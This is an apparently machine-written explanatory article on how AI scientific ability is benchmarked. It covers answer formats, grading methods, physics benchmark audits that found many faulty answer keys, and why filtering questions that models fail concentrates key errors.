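# Single answers, multi-step derivations and model-written questions as tests of AI scientific ability

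## What are the three kinds of test, and what is a score meant to show?

Researchers measure the scientific ability of artificial intelligence (AI) with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a model answers and a program or person marks. The models are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some only reply in text; others work as agents that also run code and open files. Developers use the scores to judge which changes improve a model, so a misleading benchmark can misdirect research.

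Three kinds of science benchmark are in common use. Single-answer tests score only the final answer, which may be a number, a formula, a chosen option or a short phrase. Multi-step tests also score intermediate results or arguments. In model-written tests, an AI model writes the questions, the answers or both. These categories overlap because a model can write questions in either of the first two formats.

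### The parts of a test

An *item* is one question in a test, together with its answer key and the rule for marking it. The *answer key* is the reference answer or solution that a response must match. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, each question is a short word problem, the key is a number, and a response is right if its final number equals the key.

The *grader* makes that comparison, and it can be a program, a second AI model or a person. Simple programs are the most common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a language model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Some papers used more than one method.

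A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Mean@k* is the average accuracy over k attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of items that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a one-in-five chance on every item of a test, its mean@5 will be about 20%, while its pass@5 will be about 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each of 100 questions from PHYBench, a test whose answers are formulas. The grader accepted an answer to 44 of them, which gives a pass@5 of 44%. The model's mean@5 on those questions, under the same grader, could not be higher than that.

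*Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test is said to measure. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how well it solves problems with larger numbers.

*Contamination* occurs when a model is exposed to test questions, answers or close variants before or during the test. For example, models score significantly lower on newly written questions of the same type as GSM8K's than on the originals, probably because they saw the originals in training. Contamination makes a test less valid because a model gets the same mark for remembering an answer as for working it out.

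### Two choices, four cases

Anyone building a science test must decide what to score and who writes the questions. These decisions are independent, so there are four possible combinations, and a working test exists for each.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) consists of unpublished, research-level calculations in theoretical physics. People wrote the problems, and only the final answer is graded, automatically. The First Proof challenge in mathematics also uses unpublished research problems, but people assess the whole proofs, which is much slower.

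*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tests engineering with 150 templates written by domain experts. Each template is a short program that draws fresh numbers for a problem and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. A response gets one score for its final answer and another for the share of those intermediate quantities that it states. Other multi-step tests use *checkpoints*, intermediate results that the grader scores separately. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a physics benchmark, breaks 71 research-style challenges down into 190 checkpoints. A third method is the *rubric*, a list of criteria, each worth points, for marking a long response.

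*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents write test questions in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, and only the final answer counts. The agents also assemble the data files and compute the answer key, then revise each task after other runs have tried to solve it.

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the remaining combination, model-written items with scored steps. A language model reads a published paper, drafts a map of its argument, and writes a question and a reference answer from that map. Domain experts link each piece of evidence to the right part of a figure and check the finished task. The 235 tasks give separate scores for the conclusion, the evidence and the intermediate claims. The choice of score can change the result considerably. GPT-5.5, working directly from the figures, reached the right conclusion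 in 67.7% of tasks but stated on average only 46.1% of the intermediate claims.

Whether a question is human-written or model-written is a matter of degree. A model drafted every Sci-MMR task, but experts made the final decision on each one. People wrote the templates used by Gull and colleagues, but three language models proposed the topics, and three models screened the templates before experts certified them.

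### One problem in three formats

A small materials science problem, adapted from an example by Kim and colleagues, shows how the formats differ. The task is to predict the crystal structure of caesium lead bromide (CsPbBr₃) from the sizes of its ions.

CsPbBr₃ belongs to the perovskites, compounds with the formula ABX₃. In a perovskite, each B ion sits at the centre of an octahedron of six X ions, the octahedra join at their corners, and the larger A ions fill the gaps between them. Two ratios indicate whether the ions fit together in this way. The tolerance factor tests whether the A ion suits its gap:

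t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 × (r_B + r_X))

The octahedral factor, μ = r_B / r_X, tests whether the B ion is the right size to have six X neighbours. The radii are 1.88 Å for caesium, 1.19 Å for lead and 1.96 Å for bromide (one ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). So

t = (1.88 + 1.96) / (√2 × (1.19 + 1.96)) ≈ 0.862

μ = 1.19 / 1.96 ≈ 0.607

An octahedral factor of 0.607 is well inside the range of 0.414 to 0.732 that *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides* (Bartel, Sutton and colleagues, 2018) gives for octahedra on geometric grounds. *The Fundamentals of Halide Perovskite Instability* (Prasad, Goldreich and colleagues, 2026) puts the tolerance factor of stable perovskites at roughly 0.8 to 1.0. Values near 1 correspond to the ideal cubic structure, and values from 0.8 up to 0.9 correspond to a distorted structure with tilted octahedra. CsPbBr₃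 should therefore be a distorted perovskite, and its room-temperature structure is indeed orthorhombic, meaning that the three axes of its repeating unit are at right angles but differ in length.

The item could be written as a single-answer question: "From the ionic radii, decide whether CsPbBr₃ is a cubic perovskite, a distorted perovskite or not a perovskite." The correct answer is "distorted perovskite". A program can mark the response instantly, and a random guess is right a third of the time.

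The multi-step version of the same problem has three checkpoints worth one point each: the tolerance factor (0.862), the octahedral factor (0.607) and the class. Guessing the class now earns at most one point out of three.

The two formats give different scores when a solver makes a mistake that does not change the final answer. An ion's radius depends on how many neighbours it has. Caesium has twelve in a perovskite, which gives a radius of 1.88 Å, but tables also list 1.67 Å, the value for six neighbours. A solver who uses 1.67 Å gets a tolerance factor of 0.815, which is still between 0.8 and 0.9.

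| | Caesium radius 1.88 Å | Caesium radius 1.67 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance factor | 0.862 | 0.815 |
| Octahedral factor | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Class | distorted perovskite | distorted perovskite |
| Mark as a single-answer question | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Mark as a three-checkpoint task | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The published simulation study *Mixing I and Br in Inorganic Perovskites* (2023) also uses the smaller radius. Its supporting notes list caesium at 1.67 Å and give a value of 0.815, which puts the compound in their orthorhombic range of 0.71 to 0.90.

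Whether a single-answer question catches the mistake depends on the boundaries the question writer chooses. Bartel and colleagues fitted the tolerance factor to 576 compounds of known structure and found that a range of 0.825 to 1.059 best separated perovskites from the rest. Under that rule, a compound with a tolerance factor of 0.862 counts as a perovskite and one with 0.815 does not, so using the wrong radius would give a wrong answer.

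Checkpoints also have a limitation, because very different mistakes can produce the same total. Suppose another solver computes both factors correctly but then misreads the table of classes. That solver also scores two out of three, like the one who chose the wrong radius, and only the separate checkpoint marks show which mistake each made.

A model might write the item much as Kim and colleagues' agents did. They put the radii in one data file and the classification rules in another, and left the formulas out of the question. The solver has to open the files, identify which two ratios to compute, and apply the rules. The model that writes the question also calculates the answer key, "distorted perovskite".

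When a model writes a question, the wrong radius can also get into the question itself. If the model had used 1.67 Å in its own calculation, the answer key would still read "distorted perovskite", and a reviewer who compared it with the known crystal would find nothing wrong. If the tolerance factor were also scored, the key would contain 0.815, and a solver who looked up the proper radius would lose a mark for a correct answer. A human author can make the same mistake.

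### What the score is supposed to measure

A correct answer to the CsPbBr₃ item shows less than it may appear to, because the rule behind it is rough. Bartel and colleagues found that the tolerance factor correctly classified 74% of their 576 compounds as perovskites or non-perovskites, but only 56% of the bromides. The rule happens to work for CsPbBr₃. A test made of many such items, with answer keys computed from the rule, would measure how well a model applies the rule. Its score would be poor evidence that the model can predict crystal structures, since some of the keys would not match the real crystals.

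"Scientific ability" could mean several things even in this small problem. Recall is knowing the two formulas. Calculation is using them to get 0.862. Modelling is deciding that ions may be treated as hard spheres and that caesium needs its twelve-neighbour radius. Choosing problems would mean judging whether the structure of CsPbBr₃ is worth predicting, which no test item can measure because the item's author has already chosen the question. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, describes the core of scientific work as forming hypotheses, questioning assumptions, finding mistakes and sensing which questions are promising. These abilities are closer to choosing problems than to recall or calculation, and they are hard to test because they are hard to define precisely.

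Some researchers have stopped using answer keys, arguing that real scientific problems do not come with them. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) set twelve research problems in high-energy physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, and scored each by the measure its field uses to compare published methods. They placed every score between two reference points, a submission that used no knowledge of the field and an expert's reproduction of a published method. One of the eight models won five of the twelve tasks but did not have the best average in any of the three fields, so which model looks like the better scientist depends on whether one counts wins or compares averages.

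A review by Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, found that papers introducing benchmarks often leave unclear what their tests measure. Its 29 expert reviewers worked from the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut 46,114 articles to 2,189, and screening by a language model and then by hand left 445 that introduced a benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Together, these figures imply that only about 41% of the papers had a target with a widely agreed definition. Slightly more than half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their test measured its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

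These percentages are approximate because most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the science tests of 2025 and 2026 define what they are meant to measure.

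The reviewers also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks aimed to measure an ability made up of several others, and they recommend measuring the parts separately. For the CsPbBr₃ item, that could mean asking for the tolerance-factor formula in one question and supplying it in another, so that a failure to recall the formula is not mistaken for an inability to do the arithmetic.

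## How does a single-answer test work?

The simplest single-answer question is multiple choice, in which the solver picks one option from a short list. The drawback is that a solver who knows nothing still scores. With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average. If a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

S = K + (1 − K) / 4

On four-option questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores about 70%. The formula K = (S − 0.25) / 0.75 recovers the 60%, where S is the score and K is the share of answers the model knows. But if the model can rule out two options on every question it doesn't know, it will guess right half the time and score about 80%, even though it still knows only 60% of the answers. The formula would then give 73%.

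A model can also pick the right answer from the options alone. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, showed three strong models the options without the question. In one example, the question is which item belongs in a recycling bin, and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might pick the can because soda is the only drink listed, which is a shortcut. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, and then it has more or less answered the real question. To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues had the models guess the missing question too, and counted a shortcut only when the option was right and the guessed question was wrong. In one of the 12 tests they audited, 21% of the questions had a shortcut. That figure is approximate because a language model judged whether the guessed question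 matched the real one, and even the best judge they tried agreed with human annotators only 82% of the time.

Adding answer options makes a correct guess less likely, but every extra option has to be plausible and wrong. A language model wrote the extra options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular multi-subject test. Some of these options are implausible, and some questions have more than one correct answer.

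Two well-known tests show the move away from multiple-choice questions. GPQA, released in 2023, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. By late 2025, the best models answered more than 90% of its most-used subset correctly. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025, has 2,500 questions in many subjects, and about three-quarters of them need a short exact answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47.3% over four attempts on HLE's physics questions, and 78.7% after experts had corrected or removed faulty questions.

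### Answers that nobody can guess

A question that asks for a short exact answer doesn't list options, but the solver can sometimes still guess. If the answer can only be 0, 1 or 2, the solver in effect has three options.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to rule out guessing. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. The guidelines required a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer", such as a number, a polynomial or a formula, but not a proof. "Unguessable" meant roughly that a reader who did no detailed work would have no realistic chance of guessing the answer, even in several tries.

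The allowance for several guesses matters because researchers often give a model several attempts. Suppose an answer must be one of ten values. A single blind guess is right 10% of the time, but 20 independent guesses have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including the right value. In one round of the Leipzig evaluation, which used pass@20, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions, although only 15% of its attempts were correct. It solved 19 of the 44 in no more than three of its 20 attempts. Those successes could be lucky guesses, or the model may find a hard argument only occasionally. When a question has few possible answers, the score can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Stump and colleagues concede that the rule was sometimes hard to meet, and that several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

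Other guidelines covered what made a question difficult. A question could not center on a long computation, and its solution could not depend on work that was not publicly accessible. Models also should not fail because of something trivial, such as reading a variable named π as the number. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. This selection accounts for part of those five models' low scores.

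Scores then rose. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single attempt, without web search or code. In late September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 in a single attempt with both. Better tools may account for some of the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter. Without one, it used up its token budget on repeated web searches and solved only 68. Only one question remains unsolved across all the rounds.

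### Marking by program

The reasons for using short exact answers are mostly practical. A program can mark thousands of them at almost no cost, while expert readers are slow and expensive. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved mathematics problems, a program checks every solution, because assessing written papers takes a lot of work and human readers make mistakes. As a result, the first problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most that a program could check.

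The answer key contains only the result, so a solver who reaches it by a method the question's author never considered still gets full marks. A marker who compares steps with a reference derivation, by contrast, has to recognise every valid alternative.

Formulas are harder to mark than numbers because the same formula can take many forms. One solver may write sin 2x and another 2 sin x cos x, and a program that compares the text would reject one of them. Solvers may also use different symbols for the same quantity. One remedy is to have a second language model compare the answers. For *SOOHAK*, a set of 439 mathematics problems, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-Mini to judge whether each final answer was mathematically equivalent to the key. The model was given the two answers but not the question or a solution.

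*TheoPhysEval* turns formulas into numbers rather than using a model judge, which could make errors of its own. At x = 0.7, both sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x equal 0.985, so the grader doesn't have to recognise that the two formulas are equivalent. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. The final version specifies a model of the solid and gives values for quantities such as the coupling strength, the refractive index and the axion's speed, then asks for the rate at two axion masses. One mass lies above the solid's characteristic frequency and the other below it, so the pair covers two physical cases. *TheoPhysEval* also supplies values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list of inputs does not reveal what belongs in the formula.

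A drawback of this conversion is that a number depends on choices of convention, such as how to normalise a charge, while a formula can be right up to those choices. After the final runs, the organisers found two prompts that had not fully specified their conventions, so they adjusted the key to accept the conventions they had seen the models use.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* is the most demanding single-answer test in physics so far. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that it began when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a model a problem he had solved but never published. The model failed, but came closer than Raju expected. Raju and a colleague then asked specialists for more problems of the same kind. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy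 to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere.

Some contributors took results from their private notes. More often, they changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem is about the Page time of a black hole, the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops rising. The published calculation is for a five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem is set in four dimensions. A solver would be expected to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

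Unlike the Leipzig organisers, the physicists kept problems that models could already solve, because they wanted a representative sample of research calculations. They also could not guarantee that every answer was new to the models, since some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

Five agents, each a model paired with a coding program such as Codex, attempted all 50 problems. The agents could search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" track. Most tasks had an eight-hour limit.

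| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost with web access | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (in Codex) | 49 | 46 | $116 | $95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (in Claude Code) | 46 | 46 | $240 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (in Antigravity) | 34 | 31 | $95 | $90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (in Codex) | 27 | 25 | $37 | $36 |
| GLM 5.3 (in Claude Code) | 21 | 26 | $312 | $371 |

The costs are for all 50 problems at the developers' list prices, but the organisers paid $180 for both GLM runs through a subscription. Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem with web access and $1.90 without. Most agents did about as well without the web as with it, which suggests they have memorised much of the literature.

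The weaker agents made some mistakes that a specialist would notice at once. On the Page time problem, for example, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

No agent solved one of the problems on either track. It shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms, round coefficients and no derivative above first order. The contributor's equation is

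f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which generalise the ordinary derivative to orders between 0 and 1 and depend on the function's earlier values. The term f(t − 1) is a delay: it is the function's value one unit of time earlier. Few readers would expect fractional derivatives or a delay from the words "differential equation", and the organisers accept that the problem may look unfair. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to relax their assumptions to explain data. The problem also breaks the rule that an answer should be unique, since other equations fit the curve. The organisers would have accepted any equation that visually fit the curve well, but no agent produced one. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not find the coefficients.

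### When the model disagreed with the key

Astra first scored about five problems below its final 98%. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Raju as putting the initial score in the "late eighties", with Opus close behind. Kagan-Kans recounts that the organisers gave Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and Astra's replies pointed to errors in the human work. The contributors rechecked their calculations and found subtle mistakes, and every corrected answer matched Astra's. One contributor, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now sends Astra one old paper a day to look for missed errors.

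Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Leipzig, where authors corrected four answers during the later rounds, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

These corrections are good evidence that the models were right, because the people who changed the answers had derived them in the first place. However, answers are usually rechecked only when a model disagrees with the key. If a contributor and a model made the same mistake, the wrong answer would stay in the key and the model would be marked correct. The published results don't show how often this happened, though when an answer is hard to guess, a contributor and a model are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong one by accident.

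### How certain is 49 out of 50?

Each agent attempted each problem only once per track, and a second run could have gone differently. The scores also depend on which problems were chosen, and the 50 were not a random sample. The organisers invited people they knew, and checkable calculations are easier to find in some fields, such as quantum field theory, than in others. Even if the problems had been drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, a score of 49 would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 89% to almost 100%, and a score of 46 with 81% to 98% (exact 95% confidence intervals).

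The comparison between Astra and Opus can be more precise, because both attempted the same problems. A problem that both solved, or both missed, says nothing about which agent is better. With web access, Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the agents were equally good, each of these three problems would be a coin toss, and the chance of all three going the same way is

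p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

A split this one-sided would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence that Astra is better. The test was also too easy to separate the two models. Researchers usually want p below 0.05, which would take at least six problems that one model solved and the other missed, all favoring the same model. Opus missed only four problems, so even a perfect score for Astra would have given p = 0.125. The gap between Opus and Gemini is much clearer. Opus solved 12 problems that Gemini missed and missed none that Gemini solved, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

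Opus scored zero on all three problems that separate it from Astra, but for different reasons. On one, about particles in a swirling fluid, it used starting conditions from a related paper instead of those specified in the prompt. On another, it drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. That prompt was one of the two that did not fully specify their conventions. On the third, it repeatedly hit its output limit and gave no answer, although it solved the same problem without web access.

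Agents with equal totals can also fail different problems. Without web access, both agents scored 46 and both missed the curve-fitting problem, but each missed three others that the other agent solved. Astra wrongly rejected two of its three as impossible.

The 50 problems are not fully independent, because four of them form a linked set on the electronic structure of materials. GLM solved all four without web access, but with web access it made a sign error early in the set and failed all four. That error explains most of the odd result that GLM did better without the web.

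### The work that comes before the calculation

*TheoPhysEval* acknowledges a limit: all 50 of its problems start late in the research process. Theoretical physicists try to build theories of the physical world, and they have to ask good questions of a theory and turn them into concrete calculations before there is an answer to check. Based on experience rather than measurement, the paper adds that current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and that agents asked to propose problems dwell on details that people find dull. It acknowledges that other researchers may have had different experiences.

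In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), John Sous, a co-author of the audit of physics benchmarks, likewise argues that the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter. One of his examples is Robert Laughlin's 1983 explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs when many electrons interact strongly. No computer could do the calculation directly, so Laughlin guessed a form for the electrons' wavefunction from its symmetry and limiting behaviour. A single-answer question could test whether a model can calculate with that wavefunction, but the question would give away Laughlin's main step.

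Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version of the test, because "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Harder questions exist in open research, but they have no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tries to address this in computer science by giving an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and having the paper's authors grade its output. This requires the expert labour that single-answer tests avoid, and the first trial covered only two papers.

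## How often is the test wrong rather than the model?

The answer keys in *TheoPhysEval* were corrected after a second check. Few tests are checked this way, so a low score can come from errors in the test as well as from the model's mistakes.

A model can lose a mark for three reasons. In a *model error*, the question and answer key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a *grader error*, the model's answer is right but the grader rejects it. In a *benchmark error*, the answer key is wrong, or the question is ambiguous or leaves out something the solver needs. Only model errors are evidence of a weakness in the model.

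### Right answers marked wrong

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, a rope ties them together at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the solver has to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key:

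P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

Both expressions are about 0.136P, but PHYBench's grading program scored the answer zero. The program uses an edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one expression into the other. PRISM-Physics, a test that can also score derivations, has the same problem. Its program rejected a four-part answer about a diver sinking through water, although every part agreed with the key. One difference was that the model wrote (bV₀/m)t where the key had bV₀t/m.

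The CritPt benchmark has a question about the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes interacting spins on a hexagonal lattice. The question sets the strength of the interactions to 1 and asks for the lowest energy to three decimal places. It doesn't say whether the interactions are between Pauli matrices, σ, or spin operators, S = σ/2, and physicists use both conventions. Each term in the energy is a product of two operators, so using spin operators gives an energy (1/2)² = 1/4 as large as using Pauli matrices. A solver who does the physics correctly but picks a different convention from the question's author loses the mark.

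Some answer keys are wrong. One HLE physics question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, where each θ is the angle between two stars as an observer sees them. The key gave −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The question's author had derived the correct expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

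### An audit of six physics tests

These examples come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit led by researchers at Yale University with colleagues at the trading firm Jump Trading, which helped fund it. Physicists who used the models in their own work had found them more capable than the published scores suggested. The scores had also stopped rising. Sous notes that GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32%.

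About 40 faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields from six physics tests. Three of the tests, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, contain problems like those in textbooks and exams. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on condensed matter theory) and the physics part of HLE.

On four of the tests, the auditors reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions and the 100 PHYBench questions with published solutions. It had one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen questions from PRISM-Physics and 100 from UGPhysics. The grader rejected its answers to 250 of these 502 questions. On CMT-Benchmark the auditors reviewed every question, and on CritPt they reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges that count towards the score.

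They then dropped the flawed questions from the first four tests, repaired those in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark where possible, and ran the models again with a language model as the judge on all six. The scores below are GPT-5.6 Sol's averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which is a five-attempt average published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
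|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 | | | |

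Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and 6% were model errors. But the total mixes two kinds of count. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the auditors counted every flawed question, including any the grader had marked correct. On the other four tests, they counted only rejected answers, and the test was at fault in 238 of 250, or 95%.

Of the 95 grader errors, 88 occurred on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where programs compare formulas by fixed rules. On HLE, where a language model judges the answers, only 4 of the 98 rejections were grader errors. In one of those, the tested model had given a general force law that reduces to the answer key in the limit specified in the question, with a minus sign to show the direction of the force.

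Faulty grading also distorts comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%, but after correction both scored about 90%. On CritPt, correction widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini from 15 points to 33.

Some of the remaining failures are odd mistakes. The correct answer to one HLE question is the sum of three symmetry factors, which count the equivalent ways of drawing a diagram. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals and answered 35/384 instead of 192. On another question, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the landing points of a shell's fragments, although the fragments can land at different times.

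### How far the corrected scores can be trusted

Deciding whether the question, the grader or the model is at fault takes judgement, and the reviewers often disagreed. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and gave the same label to 71%. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. Most were over whether to blame the question or the grader, which does not affect the number of model errors. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault. If all 22 had been counted as model errors, there would have been at most 34 among the 250, rather than 12. That limit assumes that the labels were right where two reviewers agreed and on the 54 answers that only one person reviewed. All the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

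More seriously, nobody reviewed the 252 questions the model had passed, so it could still earn marks by matching a wrong answer key. The corrected scores on these four tests are therefore probably somewhat too high.

Dropping the flawed questions also means that the two scores cover different questions. On HLE physics, the score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but the number of right answers per attempt fell from about 96 to about 91. The score rose only because 86 questions were dropped. On PHYBench, the number of accepted answers rose from about 27 to 78 because the new grader recognised equivalent formulas.

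The auditors reply that the model often correctly solved questions whose answer key was wrong, so the dropped questions aren't simply ones it couldn't do. They don't say how often this happened. Dropping a question that has no valid answer is fair, but the 78.7% covers only the 116 questions that were left, and the model had already solved 104 of those at least once during the audit.

CMT-Benchmark offers a better comparison because the auditors reviewed every question, kept 49 of the 50, repairing 29 of them, and used the same grader before and after. The score still rose by 26 points. But the repairs involved some discretion. One question asked which of four statements about a magnetic model were true. The answer key listed (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6 Sol answered (a) and (b). The auditors added missing assumptions, reworded (c) so that it became true, and changed the key to (a), (b) and (c).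 GPT-5.6 Sol then gave that answer.

The largest uncertainty about CritPt concerns the answer keys. The official keys are secret, so the auditors derived their own, with one reviewer per challenge. Reviewers could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with these keys before anyone had repaired a question, so repairs account for little of the rise from 32.3% to 87.5%.

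The choice of challenges doesn't explain much of the gap either. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is about 23 right answers, and even if all of them had been among the 56, the score on those 56 would have been only 40%. The rest of the gap must come from the keys, the grader or the conditions of the run. The auditors suspect the grading because they saw so many grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Artificial Analysis publishes only total scores, so outsiders can't check which answers it rejected or why.

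The auditors also argue that a review of all 70 challenges would probably still give a score far above 32%. If their keys are right, the model would score 67.5% even if it failed all 16 challenges missing from the corrected set. They also cite Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 CritPt questions. Its own model, Claude Fable 5.1, then scored 88.4%. Anthropic used a different set of corrections and a different judge, so its result independently supports the view that the original score was far too low, though not the exact figure of 87.5%.

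### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Many test makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, to make the test difficult. This also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong, so the question is kept.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong answer keys, which makes 950 sound questions and 50 faulty ones. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, the filter removes those 855 and keeps the other 95. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, assuming the models never give the same wrong answer as the key. The finished test has 145 questions, and 50 of them, or 34%, are faulty.

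In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among the submissions and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

faulty share = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong at the start. If models solve half the sound questions, and those are removed, about 10% of the remaining questions are faulty. If they solve 99%, the figure is 84%. The same formula gives the share of a model's lost marks due to wrong keys on an unfiltered test, which is one reason audits of the strongest models so often find that the test is wrong.

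According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The answer key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions (91%), but these were only 1.2% of all the questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a filter of this kind. It reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 of these, which went on to expert review. If every faulty question got through the filter, the share of faulty questions rose about 5.4 times, for example from 5% to 27%. This is a rough estimate, because people could submit the same question more than once. The experts could have removed many of the faulty questions afterwards, but the rules did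 not require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

### How much of Humanity's Last Exam is wrong?

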